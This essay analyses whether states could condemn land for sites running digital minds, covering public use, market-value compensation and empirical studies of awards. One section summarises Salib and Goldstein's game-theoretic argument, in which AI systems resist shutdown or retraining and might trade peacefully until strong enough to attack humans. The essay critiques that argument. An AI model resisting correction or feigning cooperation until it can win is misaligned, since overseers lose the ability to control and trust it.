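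The same could happen with digital minds. If a town strongly opposed a site for them, a landowner might privately welcome an order to sell. But Been and Chang distinguish this owner from one who sincerely wants to keep the property, and their argument gives no reason to override a sincere refusal. The farm family in the earlier example could make a good case that its refusal is sincere. But if its farm were one of only a few suitable sites, the city would have trouble telling whether the family was attached to the land or holding out for a higher price.

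The beneficiaries also differ. Homeless people are unquestionably members of the public, and relieving homelessness helps the neighbourhoods where they would otherwise sleep outside. Been and Chang consider the argument that a shelter serves everyone because anyone could become homeless, but reject it because similar reasoning would justify almost any use of land. The argument is even weaker for digital minds, because no human will ever become one unless mind uploading becomes possible. The article shows that a public purpose can be compatible with a small group of beneficiaries and a private provider, but not that the beneficiaries can all be beings outside the public.

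Its proposed safeguards would still be useful. A city would have to document why suitable sites were scarce and consider other ways of finding land. The original owner could buy the property back if the city did not use it for housing in time. If nobody built the promised site for digital minds, or if its operator replaced the minds with ordinary software, a buy-back right would give the former owner a remedy that the owners in New London lacked.

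### Growth and peace with AI systems

A legislature could also justify a taking by its benefits to people rather than to the minds. If the minds' work on a site would bring people jobs, tax revenue or new medicines, a court following *Kelo* would probably defer to the development plan and uphold the taking, except in states with stricter rules. This argument would apply equally to machines that felt nothing, because it doesn't count any benefit to the minds themselves.

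A less familiar argument is that giving AI systems property could prevent a war with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They expect some systems to have goals that conflict with human ones. A company that owns such a system has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it, as does the system to resist.

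They model this as a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Merely protecting AI systems from deletion and other extreme mistreatment does not reliably solve the problem. In one version, humans keep exploiting the systems but give up 1,500 of their own 5,000 points to treat them better, and the systems then do better by obeying than by attacking. But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999 points, no such concession works. The systems need at least 1,000 points to stay peaceful, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. AI systems would also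 expect humans to withdraw a protection that leaves humans worse off.

Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. In the model, each honest exchange earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 points an attack would have brought. AI systems would need property rights, since otherwise anyone could seize what they earned. They would also need to be able to sue, so that people could not extract better terms by threatening to destroy them.

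Salib and Goldstein's argument is about human safety, not AI welfare. They say it applies whether or not the systems are conscious, as long as they respond to incentives. But they think the same rights would also benefit the systems if the systems turned out to have welfare.

An obvious objection is that rights could make dangerous systems more dangerous. AI Frontiers warns that a highly capable AI could use property and contracts to gain wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win, and then attack. They answer that conflict is practically certain without rights, so the worst effect rights could have on its timing is to delay it. They would also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. But that near-certainty follows from the payoffs they chose,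 and they acknowledge that other models are possible. If humans could keep control without granting rights, granting them might create a new danger.

The arithmetic also depends on how much less the parties value later gains than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points, so an attack worth 5,000 remains the better choice. Larger gains from each exchange would restore the result, but we cannot learn from the model how large they will be.

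Even if the argument succeeds, it is a better argument for letting AI systems buy property than for taking property for them. A taking at human taxpayers' expense is a one-way transfer, and AI systems would have reason to doubt that such transfers would continue. If a system paid for the land itself, it could usually buy from a willing seller and would need the state's help mainly against holdouts. A federal court might still uphold a taking that a legislature said would reduce the risk of conflict, because the test requires only a conceivable public purpose.

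### Who could hold title?

Government ownership would be the safest arrangement constitutionally. In *Swan Lake*, the United States took title to the land, and the birds had the use of it. A state could likewise own a site and run digital minds on it. This might satisfy even Justice Thomas's narrow test in *Kelo*. However, the minds would have little protection, because a later government could close or sell the site.

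A trust could bind the owner more tightly. Human trustees would hold the land and manage it for a stated purpose. American law usually requires a private trust to have a beneficiary who can enforce it, which a digital mind currently cannot do. But many states allow trusts for the care of pets, and a state attorney general can enforce a charitable trust. Preventing cruelty to animals is an accepted charitable purpose, though it is an open question whether the welfare of digital minds would also qualify.

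A company could take title under existing law, much as private developers were supposed to occupy much of Fort Trumbull. Its directors would normally answer to shareholders rather than the minds, so the state would have to write conditions into the transfer. AI systems might one day run such a company themselves. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted bans leave open whether non-persons can run a corporation, although some newer bills would bar AI systems from corporate office.

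Direct ownership by a digital mind would require the greatest change in the law. The mind would need the legal capacity to own land, and courts would need a way to identify it. If the owner made a thousand copies of itself, a judge would have to decide whether the original alone owned the site or shared it with the copies. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems. A direct transfer would also look most like taking property from A to give it to B.

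### What would need new law

Under existing federal doctrine, courts could most easily uphold a taking that promised economic growth for humans. They could probably also uphold one based on people's concern for digital minds, especially if the government kept title to the property, but the wildlife cases support this only by analogy. Before courts could treat the minds as members of the public, a legislature would have to give them a legal status that they lack everywhere in the country.

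Even if judges would accept a purpose as a public use, the government needs statutory authority to take land for it. The statute for the Mississippi refuge allowed the Secretary of the Interior only to "purchase or rent" land. The Fifth Circuit held that, under the general federal condemnation statute, this authority to buy included the power to condemn. No federal agency appears to have authority to buy land for the welfare of digital minds. If Congress granted it, the power to condemn would probably come with it unless Congress said otherwise. Congress could also require the consent of the state where the land lay, as it did for bird refuges.

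## How do courts set the price of taken property?

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation but gives no formula for it. In 1888, Congress tried to supply one for a lock and dam on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania, which a private company had built a few years earlier at the federal government's urging. Congress authorised a purchase for up to $161,733.13, or condemnation if the company would not sell, and ordered that the price leave out the company's right to charge tolls. The trial court followed this instruction and set the value at $209,000, although the company had offered to prove that the lock and dam were worth at least $450,000 with the tolls.

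In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for a company's right to charge tolls as well as for its lock and dam. Legislators may decide which property the public needs, but courts must decide the compensation because the buyer should not set the price. The Court read "just compensation" as "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken." Anything less would make one person bear more than a fair share of the cost of government. A statute authorising takings for digital minds therefore could not order courts to ignore part of a property's value.

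### Market value as the measure

A full equivalent could mean what the owner paid, what a replacement would cost or what the owner would accept. American courts settled early on market value. In *Olson v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court said that the owner "must be made whole, but is not entitled to more," and should receive the property's market value at the time of the taking, in money. This may be more or less than the owner invested, so the owner keeps any gain or bears any loss.

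In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that where similar property has rarely sold, estimating what a willing buyer would pay involves at best "a guess by informed persons." It also told courts to disregard the land's special usefulness to its present owner or to the taker, though either could raise the price in a real negotiation. Excluding the special usefulness to the owner is one reason market value leaves some subjective value uncompensated.

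### Three ways to appraise a property

Courts usually value ordinary property by comparing it with similar properties that sold recently, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Valuation Problems in Transportation-Related Takings in Eminent Domain*. The appraiser adjusts each sale price for differences. Suppose a farm near the one in the earlier example sold last year for $360,000. The appraiser might add $25,000 because land prices have risen since, add $30,000 because the family's soil is better, and subtract $15,000 because the other farm had a newer barn. The result is $400,000. Only voluntary sales are good evidence. In a depressed market, many recent sales may be foreclosures, which an owner can argue are not comparable, according to a legal digest from the National Academies Press.

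A second method converts the income a property can earn into a present value. If the farm would bring in $20,000 a year in rent after expenses, and buyers of such land expect a 5% annual return, it is worth $20,000 ÷ 0.05, or $400,000. A one-point drop in that rate, to 4%, would raise the value to $500,000. Appraisers mostly use this method for property such as apartment buildings. Arizona's transportation department told the digest's researchers that the method was impossible to use for farmland where rents are too low. The income matters only as evidence of what buyers would pay. One Illinois court refused to add anything for a soap factory's capacity to earn profits.

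The third method takes the cost of rebuilding, subtracts depreciation and adds the value of the land. It suits churches, schools and train stations, which are seldom sold. If a church would cost $3,000,000 to rebuild, has lost 40% of its value through age and outdated design, and stands on land worth $500,000, the method gives $2,300,000. An appraiser might use it for a specialised computing site with few potential buyers. But depreciation includes obsolescence as well as physical wear, so old equipment could add little to the price even if it still worked.

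These methods can produce quite different values for the same property. The Interagency Land Acquisition Conference's *Uniform Appraisal Standards for Federal Land Acquisitions* (2016) therefore include a final step in which the appraiser reconciles the results into one opinion of value.

### Highest and best use

Appraisers value taken land according to its "highest and best use", whether or not the owner uses it that way. This is the reasonably probable and legal use that is physically possible, financially feasible and gives the highest value. If housebuilders would pay $600,000 for the family's farm, its market value is $600,000, even if the family only grazes sheep there.

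The use a court chooses can also determine how it values the property. The Transportation Research Board describes a Connecticut tax case about an aircraft-parts plant with 26-foot ceilings in places and environmentally controlled clean rooms. The owner wanted the court to consider other industrial uses, which would have made sales of other factories relevant. The court decided that the existing use was the best one, found no comparable sales and relied on the income method.

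In *Olson*, the Supreme Court excluded any value that depended on events the owner could not show to be reasonably probable. If zoning rules prohibited computing sites on the family's land, the family would have to show that the rules were likely to change before it could claim the price of such a site.

### Who keeps the gain

A taking can make land far more valuable to its new holder than it was to the old one. In the early twentieth century, Boston took 2,955 square feet of land for a street. The local Chamber of Commerce owned the land, a savings bank held a mortgage on it, and a neighbouring wharf company had the right to cross it and keep it open to light and air. The three together asked for the land's value without any restrictions, which both sides agreed was $60,000. The city replied that the Chamber had lost little, because the wharf company's rights made the land almost worthless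 to a buyer, and that the wharf company had lost nothing, because a public street would stay open anyway. Both sides agreed that the compensation would be $5,000 if the city was right.

The Supreme Court accepted the lower figure in *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910). Justice Holmes wrote that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained." Because nobody had owned the plot free of restrictions, the owners could not create a $60,000 loss by combining their claims after the taking.

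This rule favours super-beneficiaries. A digital mind would pay the same price whether it stood to gain twice as much from a site as the human owner or a thousand times as much, and it would keep all of the gain above that price. In a voluntary sale, the owner could bargain for a share of that surplus. But if owners could claim the taker's gain in court, they could obtain the same surplus that condemnation is meant to stop them from holding out for.

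An owner can still share in the gain when other buyers want the land for the same purpose. In *Boom Co. v. Patterson*, which the Court discussed in *Olson*, a company condemned three islands in the Mississippi to form part of a boom, an enclosure for floating logs. The jury valued the islands at $300 for other purposes and added $9,058.33 because they were well suited to a boom. The trial court required a reduction to $5,500, and the Supreme Court upheld that award. The islands' suitability counted toward the price because the owner or someone else could also have built a boom there.

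The landowners in *Olson* lost a similar claim. Dams in Canada had raised the Lake of the Woods, and the United States, acting under a treaty with Britain, condemned the right to flood Minnesota's shore. The owners offered to prove that storing water in the lake added power capacity worth more than $1 million a year and that power companies were competing to control it. Olson claimed $16,563 for about 55 acres. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the land's value as part of a reservoir, and the jury awarded $490.

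The Supreme Court upheld the award because no private buyer could have acquired the whole shoreline, which lay in two countries and belonged to hundreds of private owners, Indian tribes and several governments. Evidence that the land was physically suited to a reservoir therefore did not prove that it had a market value for that use. The Court also disregarded prices that people had paid in the hope of selling to the government.

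*Miller* concerned land whose price had risen because of the government's own plans. A federal dam at Shasta, California, was going to flood a railway, and by March 1936 surveyors had staked out possible new routes through mostly uncleared brush. The government had definitely committed to the project by August 1937. When it condemned the land for the new line in December 1938, a settlement called Boomtown had grown up there. The owners wanted the full December price, but the Court excluded any increase the project had caused since August 1937. Otherwise, the public would have paid for speculation about its own purchases.

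If a new dam or park makes nearby land more valuable and the government later decides to take that land too, it must pay the higher price, unless the land was probably within the project's scope when the government committed to it. This can be hard to judge, and the Bureau of Land Management's *Collection of References to Legal Instruction UASFLA 6th Ed* directs appraisers to seek legal instructions if the project may have affected the market value.

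The exclusion can also protect owners. People may stop buying or repairing houses in a neighbourhood that they expect the government to demolish. The Federal Transit Administration's *Guide for Preparing an Appraisal Scope of Work* (2023) tells appraisers to disregard decreases as well as increases in market value caused by the project or by the likelihood of acquisition. An agency therefore cannot announce a taking, wait for prices to fall and pay the reduced amount.

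### When courts depart from market value

Courts may use another measure if market value is too difficult to find, or if paying it would be manifestly unjust to the owner or the public. Roads and sewers are examples of the first exception because they are rarely sold. The second is narrow, and it did not cover three nonprofit summer camps along the Delaware River that the United States condemned in 1970, which belonged to a Lutheran church body.

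In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the Supreme Court held that market value was enough compensation for a church body whose camps were taken by the government. The government had offered $485,400. The church body asked for about $5.8 million, the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere to continue its work. New camps would have to meet expensive regulations from which the old ones were exempt. A jury set the market value at $740,000.

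The camps' market value was not hard to find, since the government's expert had identified 11 recent sales of comparable facilities nearby. The Court also saw no manifest injustice in paying only market value. Many owners, such as a family with an old house built to its own tastes, cannot replace their property for the price it would sell for. The church body had no duty to open new camps, so it might have spent the larger sum needed to replace them on something else. The camps' benefit to the community did not raise the award, because the owner could not claim compensation for the public's loss.

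Justice Byron White agreed and doubted that even a duty to rebuild should justify a higher payment. He pointed out that new buildings cost more than old ones but are also worth more and last longer. Five years later, the Court applied the market-value rule to a city landfill that the city had to replace, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984) summarises.

### A home sold for unpaid tax

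In June 2026, the Court allowed a larger departure from market value, but in a tax foreclosure case rather than an eminent domain case. Officials in Isabella County, Michigan, claimed that the Pung family owed $2,241.93 in property tax. The county foreclosed on the family's home, which it had assessed at $194,400, and sold it at auction for $76,008. The buyer resold it within 18 months for $195,000. The county kept all the auction proceeds until a federal court ordered it to pay the family $73,766.07, the auction price minus the debt. The family wanted compensation based on the home's market value instead.

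In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the price at a tax sale is the correct baseline for compensation, at least when officials conduct the sale fairly in light of the country's history of such sales. Justice Samuel Alito cited federal and state laws going back to the eighteenth century that gave owners only the money left after the debt was paid. He reasoned that owners can usually avoid a tax sale by borrowing against the property or selling it themselves. A rule based on market value could make the government lose money collecting a debt. If a $100,000 property sold for $60,000 to cover a $20,000 debt, the government would owe the former owner $80,000, which is $20,000 more than the sale raised. The Court also rejected the Pung family's argument that the loss was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment.

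The Court kept market value as the default in eminent domain. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a blog by co-counsel for the Pungs, also interprets the ruling as limited to tax sales. The distinction makes sense, because an owner whose land the state wants for a road cannot keep it by paying a bill. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, objects that the ruling abandons the principle that payment should be based on the owner's loss, and that none of the precedents Alito cited settled the issue. The objection has some force, since one of those precedents, for example, interpreted the Bankruptcy Code and not the Takings Clause.

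All nine justices supported the outcome, but they did not agree that the county had treated the Pungs fairly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Ketanji Brown Jackson, stressed that the Court had not yet defined a fair auction. Thomas declined to join the part of Alito's opinion that rejected the family's arguments for market value. Thomas wrote a separate opinion, which Gorsuch joined except for one footnote, saying that the family had never owed the tax. He added that officials historically had to try selling a debtor's personal goods, or only part of the land, before selling all the land. He tentatively concluded that the county had probably violated the Constitution. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which may consider complaints about the procedure if the family raised them in time.

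*Pung* does not let a state pay the farm family an auction price when it condemns the farm for digital minds. A state that wanted cheap land might instead tax it heavily and sell the farms of owners who could not pay the tax. Those owners would have less protection on price, but they could still challenge an unfair sale.

### Three prices for the same farm

The family's farm is worth $400,000 as farmland and $2,000,000 to the project that would run digital minds there. The court's award depends on who else wants the farm, as three hypothetical cases show.

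In the first case, digital minds have no money and cannot own property, and nobody bids on their behalf. All the recent buyers in the area are farmers, so a court would award $400,000. The minds might have wonderful lives on the site, but the prices in comparable sales would not reflect that.

In the second case, digital minds already bid in the general market, either directly or through companies that run them. For several years, they have bought farms with good power connections for about $1,200,000 each. The farm's highest and best use is now a computing site, and the court would award $1,200,000 because the owner could have sold to another bidder, as the owner of the islands in the Mississippi could have. The family would not get the full $2,000,000, since the last $800,000 is value the land has only for this project. For a computing site that needed forty adjoining farms, the court would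 count the higher price only if private buyers had a realistic chance of acquiring them all.

In the third case, nobody wants computing sites until the state announces a project that includes the farm. Speculators then buy neighbouring farms for $900,000 each. Under *Miller*, the court would ignore that increase and award $400,000.

| Source of demand | Price of similar farms at the taking | Award | Project's gain after paying |
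|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds cannot bid | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| They bid in the general market | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Only the condemning project wants the site | $900,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |

The soil, the family and the benefit to the minds are the same in every row, but the awards differ because the court asks what the owner could have obtained from someone other than the taker. The award also depends on when the state decides to take the land. If the farm in the third case had been outside the original plan and the state later decided to take it, the family could keep the increase in value that came from being near the new site, but not the increase that came from speculation about a future condemnation.

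In the first and third cases, the family receives $120,000 less than its $520,000 reserve price. In the second, it receives far more than it would have accepted when only farmers wanted the land. But the state has less reason to force a sale in that case, because many other owners would sell for $1,200,000.

Property rights for AI systems, like those Salib and Goldstein propose, could therefore raise the compensation that human owners receive. Keeping digital minds out of the market would make it cheaper to condemn land for them. A state might forbid them to buy land shortly before it began taking land for them. Owners could argue that the ban was part of the project, so appraisers should disregard any fall in price it caused. That argument would be much weaker if the legislature had passed the ban years earlier for unrelated reasons.

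## What does market value leave unpaid?

An award of $400,000 gives the farm family what other buyers would have paid for the land, but the family would not have sold for less than $520,000. That shortfall is one of three losses that *Just Enough* (Fennell, 2013) lists, repeating a list from an earlier article. The owner loses the amount by which they value the property above its market price, the chance to bargain for a share of the gain, and the freedom to choose when to sell.

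### What owners lose

Owners often value property for reasons that no buyer shares. Lee (2013), in *Just Undercompensation*, imagines an astronomer who builds an observatory at home, and someone acutely sensitive to sunlight who alters a house to block nearly all of it. Most buyers would pay nothing extra for either change, and might pay less for the dark house. Ordinary alterations also lose value on resale. Maciá, in *Pinning Down Subjective Valuations* (2016), cites a survey of 35 kinds of remodelling project that found American homeowners recovered about 66 cents for each dollar they spent.

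The chance to bargain can be worth much more. The project would pay up to $2,000,000 for the farm, so if the two sides split the gain evenly, the family would receive $1,260,000. Fennell compares ownership to a lottery ticket that wins when an important project needs the land. Condemnation denies the owner that gain. However, some projects would never have started without the power to condemn, and in those cases the owner had no private deal to lose. The law also removes this bargaining power deliberately, to prevent holdouts.

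Market value cannot cover the loss of the freedom to choose when to sell, because it is the price of a sale that both sides wanted. That freedom has two parts. A homeowner can stay until the house matters less to them or a better opportunity comes along, and an investor can wait until an investment pays off. In a condemnation, a landlord who lives elsewhere loses only the freedom to wait for the investment to pay off, while a tenant loses only the freedom to stay.

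The $120,000 in the farm example therefore covers only the first item on Fennell's list. A court that awarded the full $520,000 would still have denied the family the chance to ask for more or to refuse to sell.

### Moving costs and lost customers

A family forced to leave must also hire movers, search for another home and get to know a new neighbourhood. A business may lose its customers. The constitutional standard often leaves out such incidental losses, although statutes now cover some of them.

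In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court explained why owners are not paid for the personal value of their property. The government had taken over a laundry in Omaha for the Army from November 1942 until 1946, and the company stopped serving its regular customers during that time. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a property's value to its owner may "differ widely from its value to the taker", and that the fair measure is the value one owner can transfer to another. He treated the loss of any further, personal value as a burden that citizens share, since the state may condemn anyone's property for the common good.

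The Court still gave the laundry a chance at more money. It sent the case back so the trial judge could consider the value of the laundry's trade routes, meaning its established business with regular customers, up to the value of controlling them temporarily. An owner who loses a site permanently can try to move the business, but the laundry was waiting to get its plant back. Trade routes also differ from a family's memories because a buyer will pay for a list of loyal customers.

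Frankfurter's reason explains why owners, who all run the risk of condemnation, might accept some unpaid loss. It is less persuasive as a reason to leave that loss with the few whose property is taken. It is weaker still for a transfer to digital minds that cannot own property, because they would benefit from the system without running the same risk.

### Property bound up with a person

In a 1982 article, *Property and Personhood*, which Lee summarises, the legal scholar Margaret Radin distinguished two ways of holding property. People hold "fungible" property, of which money is the clearest case, purely as a means to something else, so other goods of the same market value can replace it perfectly. "Personal" property is part of how people understand themselves as continuing individuals, and losing it causes pain that a replacement cannot relieve.

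The same object can be fungible or personal, depending on who holds it. A wedding ring is fungible to a jeweller but personal to a spouse, and an apartment is fungible to a commercial landlord but often personal to its tenant. Radin treated the distinction as a continuum and thought that no payment could be just for a few objects at the personal end. She also argued that the Constitution should leave personal property with its holder except in dire cases.

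By this standard, market value comes close to full payment for shares, warehouses, rented-out flats and land that a developer is holding for resale. It is least adequate for homes, heirlooms and farms that a family has worked for generations. Much of what digital minds would need, such as chips, power stations and data centres, belongs to companies and investors who hold it for profit. A programme that took only such property would leave much less attachment uncompensated than one that took homes, although the companies could still lose business. The farm in the example is a harder case because its location makes it useful to the project and the family is attached to that particular farm.

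### Does the market price already include attachment?

Lee argues that scholars have exaggerated how much market value leaves unpaid. In a development of identical houses, each willing seller holds out for a price that covers everything the house is worth to her, including its convenient location, her fond memories and the trouble of moving. If a court uses these sales to value a neighbour's identical house, the neighbour is paid for a typical amount of attachment as well as for the building and land.

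On this account, market value leaves out an owner's attachment only to the extent that the attachment is unusually strong. It also doesn't compensate for lost autonomy or for the value of holding out against a particular buyer. Lee accepts that the argument works less well when there are few comparable sales. For instance, an appraiser who values a building from its rental income will probably miss sentimental value altogether.

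One objection is that people who sell care less about their homes than people who stay, because those who stay would already have sold if they valued their homes at or below the market price. Lee replies that selling is expensive and that many owners do not know the price. In a 2011 survey by the mortgage company Fannie Mae, 38% of homeowners said they never or almost never checked their home's value, and another 26% checked only once every few years.

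Lee adds that owners who don't sell can also affect the price. Suppose Adams would sell a plot for anything above $14,000, and Jackson would pay up to $20,000. Van Buren owns a similar plot and would sell for $16,000. If Adams asked for more than that, Jackson would buy from Van Buren, so the price will be between $14,000 and $16,000. If Van Buren instead wanted $19,000, Adams could charge up to that amount. The midpoint of the range would rise from $15,000 to $16,500, even though Van Buren sells in neither case.

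Fennell answers that only owners who are nearly willing to sell influence the market price. In her example, two owners value identical houses at $200,000 and $300,000, and two buyers would each pay up to $250,000. The buyers bid the first owner's house up to just under $250,000. The price would be the same if the second owner valued her house at $3 million, because she would not sell for $250,000 in either case.

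People who choose to sell their homes are also an unusual group. Many have changed jobs, separated from a partner or never grown attached to the house. Others are leaving for something better, such as a new job in another city, which makes up for losses the sale price does not cover. Fennell compares houses to wedding rings. The price of second-hand rings is a poor guide to what a ring means to a happily married person, because many of the sellers are divorced. Old houses also compete with new ones, whose builders have no sentimental attachment to include in the price.

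Fennell's argument about sentimental value is stronger than Lee's. Lee even concedes in a footnote that if attachment grows with time, the people who set market prices will mostly have relatively little of it. But market value does not underpay everyone. Fennell accepts that it can exceed what some owners would have taken, for instance when a housing shortage has pushed up prices and they have not noticed.

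### Must the public pay for unusual attachment?

Lee argues that fairness does not always require the public to cover losses that market value leaves unpaid, even large ones. Lee draws on nuisance law, which lets landowners sue neighbours over things like noise and smells. Someone who suffers only because they are unusually sensitive generally cannot recover damages, since property owners have a duty not to ask too much of the community. Lee thinks an owner who demands payment for an unusually strong attachment, or who holds out for a huge price, similarly asks too much of the public.

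The comparison with a sensitive neighbour in a nuisance case is strongest when a project needs many adjoining plots and one owner's refusal stops the other owners from selling. It is weaker for a single farm, because the farm family only wants to keep its own land, while the sensitive neighbour wants to restrict what other people do on theirs.

Tort law, by contrast, requires someone who deliberately injures another person to pay for all the harm, however fragile the victim turns out to be. Lee replies that a lawful taking is not a wrong, because if it were, the natural response would be to ban it. On this view, owners have a claim to compensation, but not necessarily for their whole loss. This reply isn't decisive, since a law could permit takings only if the state compensated owners for their whole loss.

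Lee also considers whether courts should measure "typical" attachment by looking only at owners who refuse to sell. Some would refuse any price, so the state could never afford to take their property. Others would demand so much that a useful project became impossible or left little benefit for anyone else. Lee asks readers to choose between two worlds of four people. In the first, one person has 100 units of wealth and the others have none. In the second, each person has 20. Many people would choose the second, even though its total is only 80. Lee compares this argument to Nozick's utility monster, with the owner's enormous valuation corresponding to the monster's utility.

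If the digital mind receiving the property were a super-beneficiary, it, rather than the family, would have the enormous valuation, and the family's attachment would be modest. Someone who agrees with Lee that one party's extreme valuation should not override everyone else's claims has a reason to resist the digital mind's demand too.

Lee still thinks the public should pay for lost autonomy. Taking property from a few people for everyone else's benefit risks treating their freedom as less important, and a payment that costs the taker something is a way to acknowledge their equal standing. Lee therefore thinks the payment should be the same for everyone and rejects bonuses set as a percentage of the property's value. Lee is undecided about compensating unusually strong sentimental attachment, and sees a difference between loving a childhood home and loving an elaborate weathervane just as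 much.

Lee argues that the insult is greater when the state gives the property to another private party, though less so if the recipient is poorer or weaker than the owner. Digital minds without money or legal rights might count as weaker than a farm family, but a large company that ran them would not.

Fennell agrees that the state need not pay for every loss, but questions why it must always pay for lost autonomy. Owners benefit from a society that can build roads and other public works, and in return they might reasonably agree to give up some of the advantages of ownership if the state needs their land. Market value may be "just enough" where this bargain holds, but all three unpaid losses become a problem where it fails, for instance because the state regularly takes property from weak owners for powerful private parties. Fennell also doubts that money can make up for lost autonomy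 at all.

The bargain might therefore still hold for transfers to digital minds if human owners also benefited, for example if the project brought the family's community new medicines or cheaper power. If all the benefit went to the minds, the family would, by Fennell's reasoning, get little in return for what market value left out.

### How large is the gap?

Maciá estimated that owners would need about 22% more than market value to make up for giving up their homes. The estimate comes from surveys of how satisfied people were with their lives before and after they moved, because owners who are asked what their homes are worth to them have a reason to exaggerate.

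The data came mainly from the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2009 and followed them when they moved. In most years, it asked them to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Maciá added later interviews from a successor survey. To make the movers more like people whose homes the government takes, Maciá counted only those who had said before the move that they wanted to stay where they were. This left 1,306 moves by owners and 841 by renters.

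Renters also have to pack up and leave, but they do not give up a home they own. After adjusting for income, employment, family circumstances and the reason for the move, Maciá therefore attributed any extra fall in owners' satisfaction to losing an owned home at market price. In the first year, owners' satisfaction was 0.0958 points lower than it would have been if they had rented. There was no clear difference in the next two years.

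Maciá estimated that each extra pound of household income raised satisfaction by 0.0000029 points. At that rate, a 0.0958-point loss of satisfaction is equivalent to losing about £33,034 of income. That is 22% of the value of the average owned home in the survey, which was worth around £150,000. The estimate does not include moving costs.

The method avoids asking owners to name a price, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the reason for a move affects owners and renters equally. Among the movers, 159 owners had separated from a partner, compared with 44 renters. If separation is harder on people who owned a home together, the estimate is too high. The method also assumes that British results apply to Americans, and that the effect of income on satisfaction shows how much money would make up for losing a home.

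The figure is also statistically fragile. The fall in satisfaction is significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. Even if the value of a pound is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from slightly below zero to about 47% of the home's value. The two numbers in the calculation also come from different statistical models. The model that produced the 0.0958 found a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect of income. Using that effect would put the loss at about £394,000, more than two and a half times the value of the average home.

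Maciá regards 22% as a minimum, because people who choose to move are probably less attached to their homes than people whom the state forces out. That is a good reason to think the method misses some of the loss, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true average could still be below 22%. The study is better evidence that a gap probably exists than of its exact size.

### The recipient's gain and the owner's loss

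The farm family's reserve price is $520,000, which is $120,000, or 30%, above market value. If the family had the average attachment that Maciá estimated for British homes, its reserve price would be $488,000. A court cannot determine from an average what a particular family would accept.

The project still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test easily, but the size of its gain has no effect on the family's loss. Suppose the court awards $400,000 whatever the project is worth:

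| Value to the project | Combined gain or loss | Project's gain after paying | Family's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | −$70,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,480,000 | $1,600,000 | $120,000 |
| $20,000,000 | $19,480,000 | $19,600,000 | $120,000 |

Courts disregard the taker's gain, as they did with the Boston street, so the family would be $120,000 short no matter how much a digital mind gained from the site. If the digital mind values the site more highly, the project can more easily pay the difference, but the market-value standard gives the project no reason to.

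The first row shows a separate problem. The project gains $50,000 while the family loses $120,000, so the taking destroys value, but it still looks worthwhile to a taker who pays $400,000. Something similar may have happened in a case Maciá describes from Palm Beach County, Florida. In 1999, officials authorised taking a couple's home of twenty years to build a golf course. The county never built it, and in 2006 it sold the land to a local university at a substantial loss.

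A true super-beneficiary would seldom cause this kind of waste, because its gain would far exceed the owner's loss. The remaining complaint would be about fairness. But officials would first have to know that the gain was real, and having to pay the family's full $520,000 would give them more reason to check.

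## What do owners receive in practice?

The farm family's shortfall is $120,000 if the state pays the farm's full market value. But many owners receive far less or far more than market value. Most of them settle with the agency, so no court sets their price.

To measure how well owners are compensated, researchers need an estimate of market value that does not come from either side's appraiser. They usually use a large number of ordinary sales to calculate how much features such as size and location add to the price, then predict what each condemned property would have sold for.

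### Settlements and court awards in New York City

*An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (Chang 2010) used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners settled with New York City between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners received less than market value, about 40% received more, and fewer than 10% received about market value. Payments below 50% or above 150% of market value were common for both homes and other property.

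Chang blames inaccurate, bias-prone appraisal methods. Nothing in the available data predicted which owners would do well. Some of the spread probably reflects errors in Chang's own estimates, since no statistical model includes everything a buyer would notice, but these errors are unlikely to explain all of the extreme payments.

Going to court did not usually help owners. *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang 2011) found that judges mostly sided with the condemning agency in cases from 1990 to 2003. For 27 of the properties, Chang could compare each side's figure with a market value estimated from about 7,500 sales. Every owner had claimed more than the estimate. Many of the agencies' offers and the courts' awards were also above it, but the agencies' figures were the closest. Perhaps agencies value property more carefully when they expect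 a judge to examine their work, or perhaps the owners who sue differ from those who settle, but a sample of 27 is too small to tell.

### Cheap and expensive property in Chicago

*An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (Munch, 1976) found that Chicago tended to underpay owners of low-value parcels and overpay owners of high-value ones. The study examined roughly 770 parcels that the city acquired for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970, and estimated their value from private sales in similar parts of the city. A parcel worth $7,000 brought its owner about $5,000, one worth $13,000 brought about its market value, and one worth $40,000 might bring two or three times its value. On average, the city paid 27% more than the estimated value in court and 45% more in settlements.

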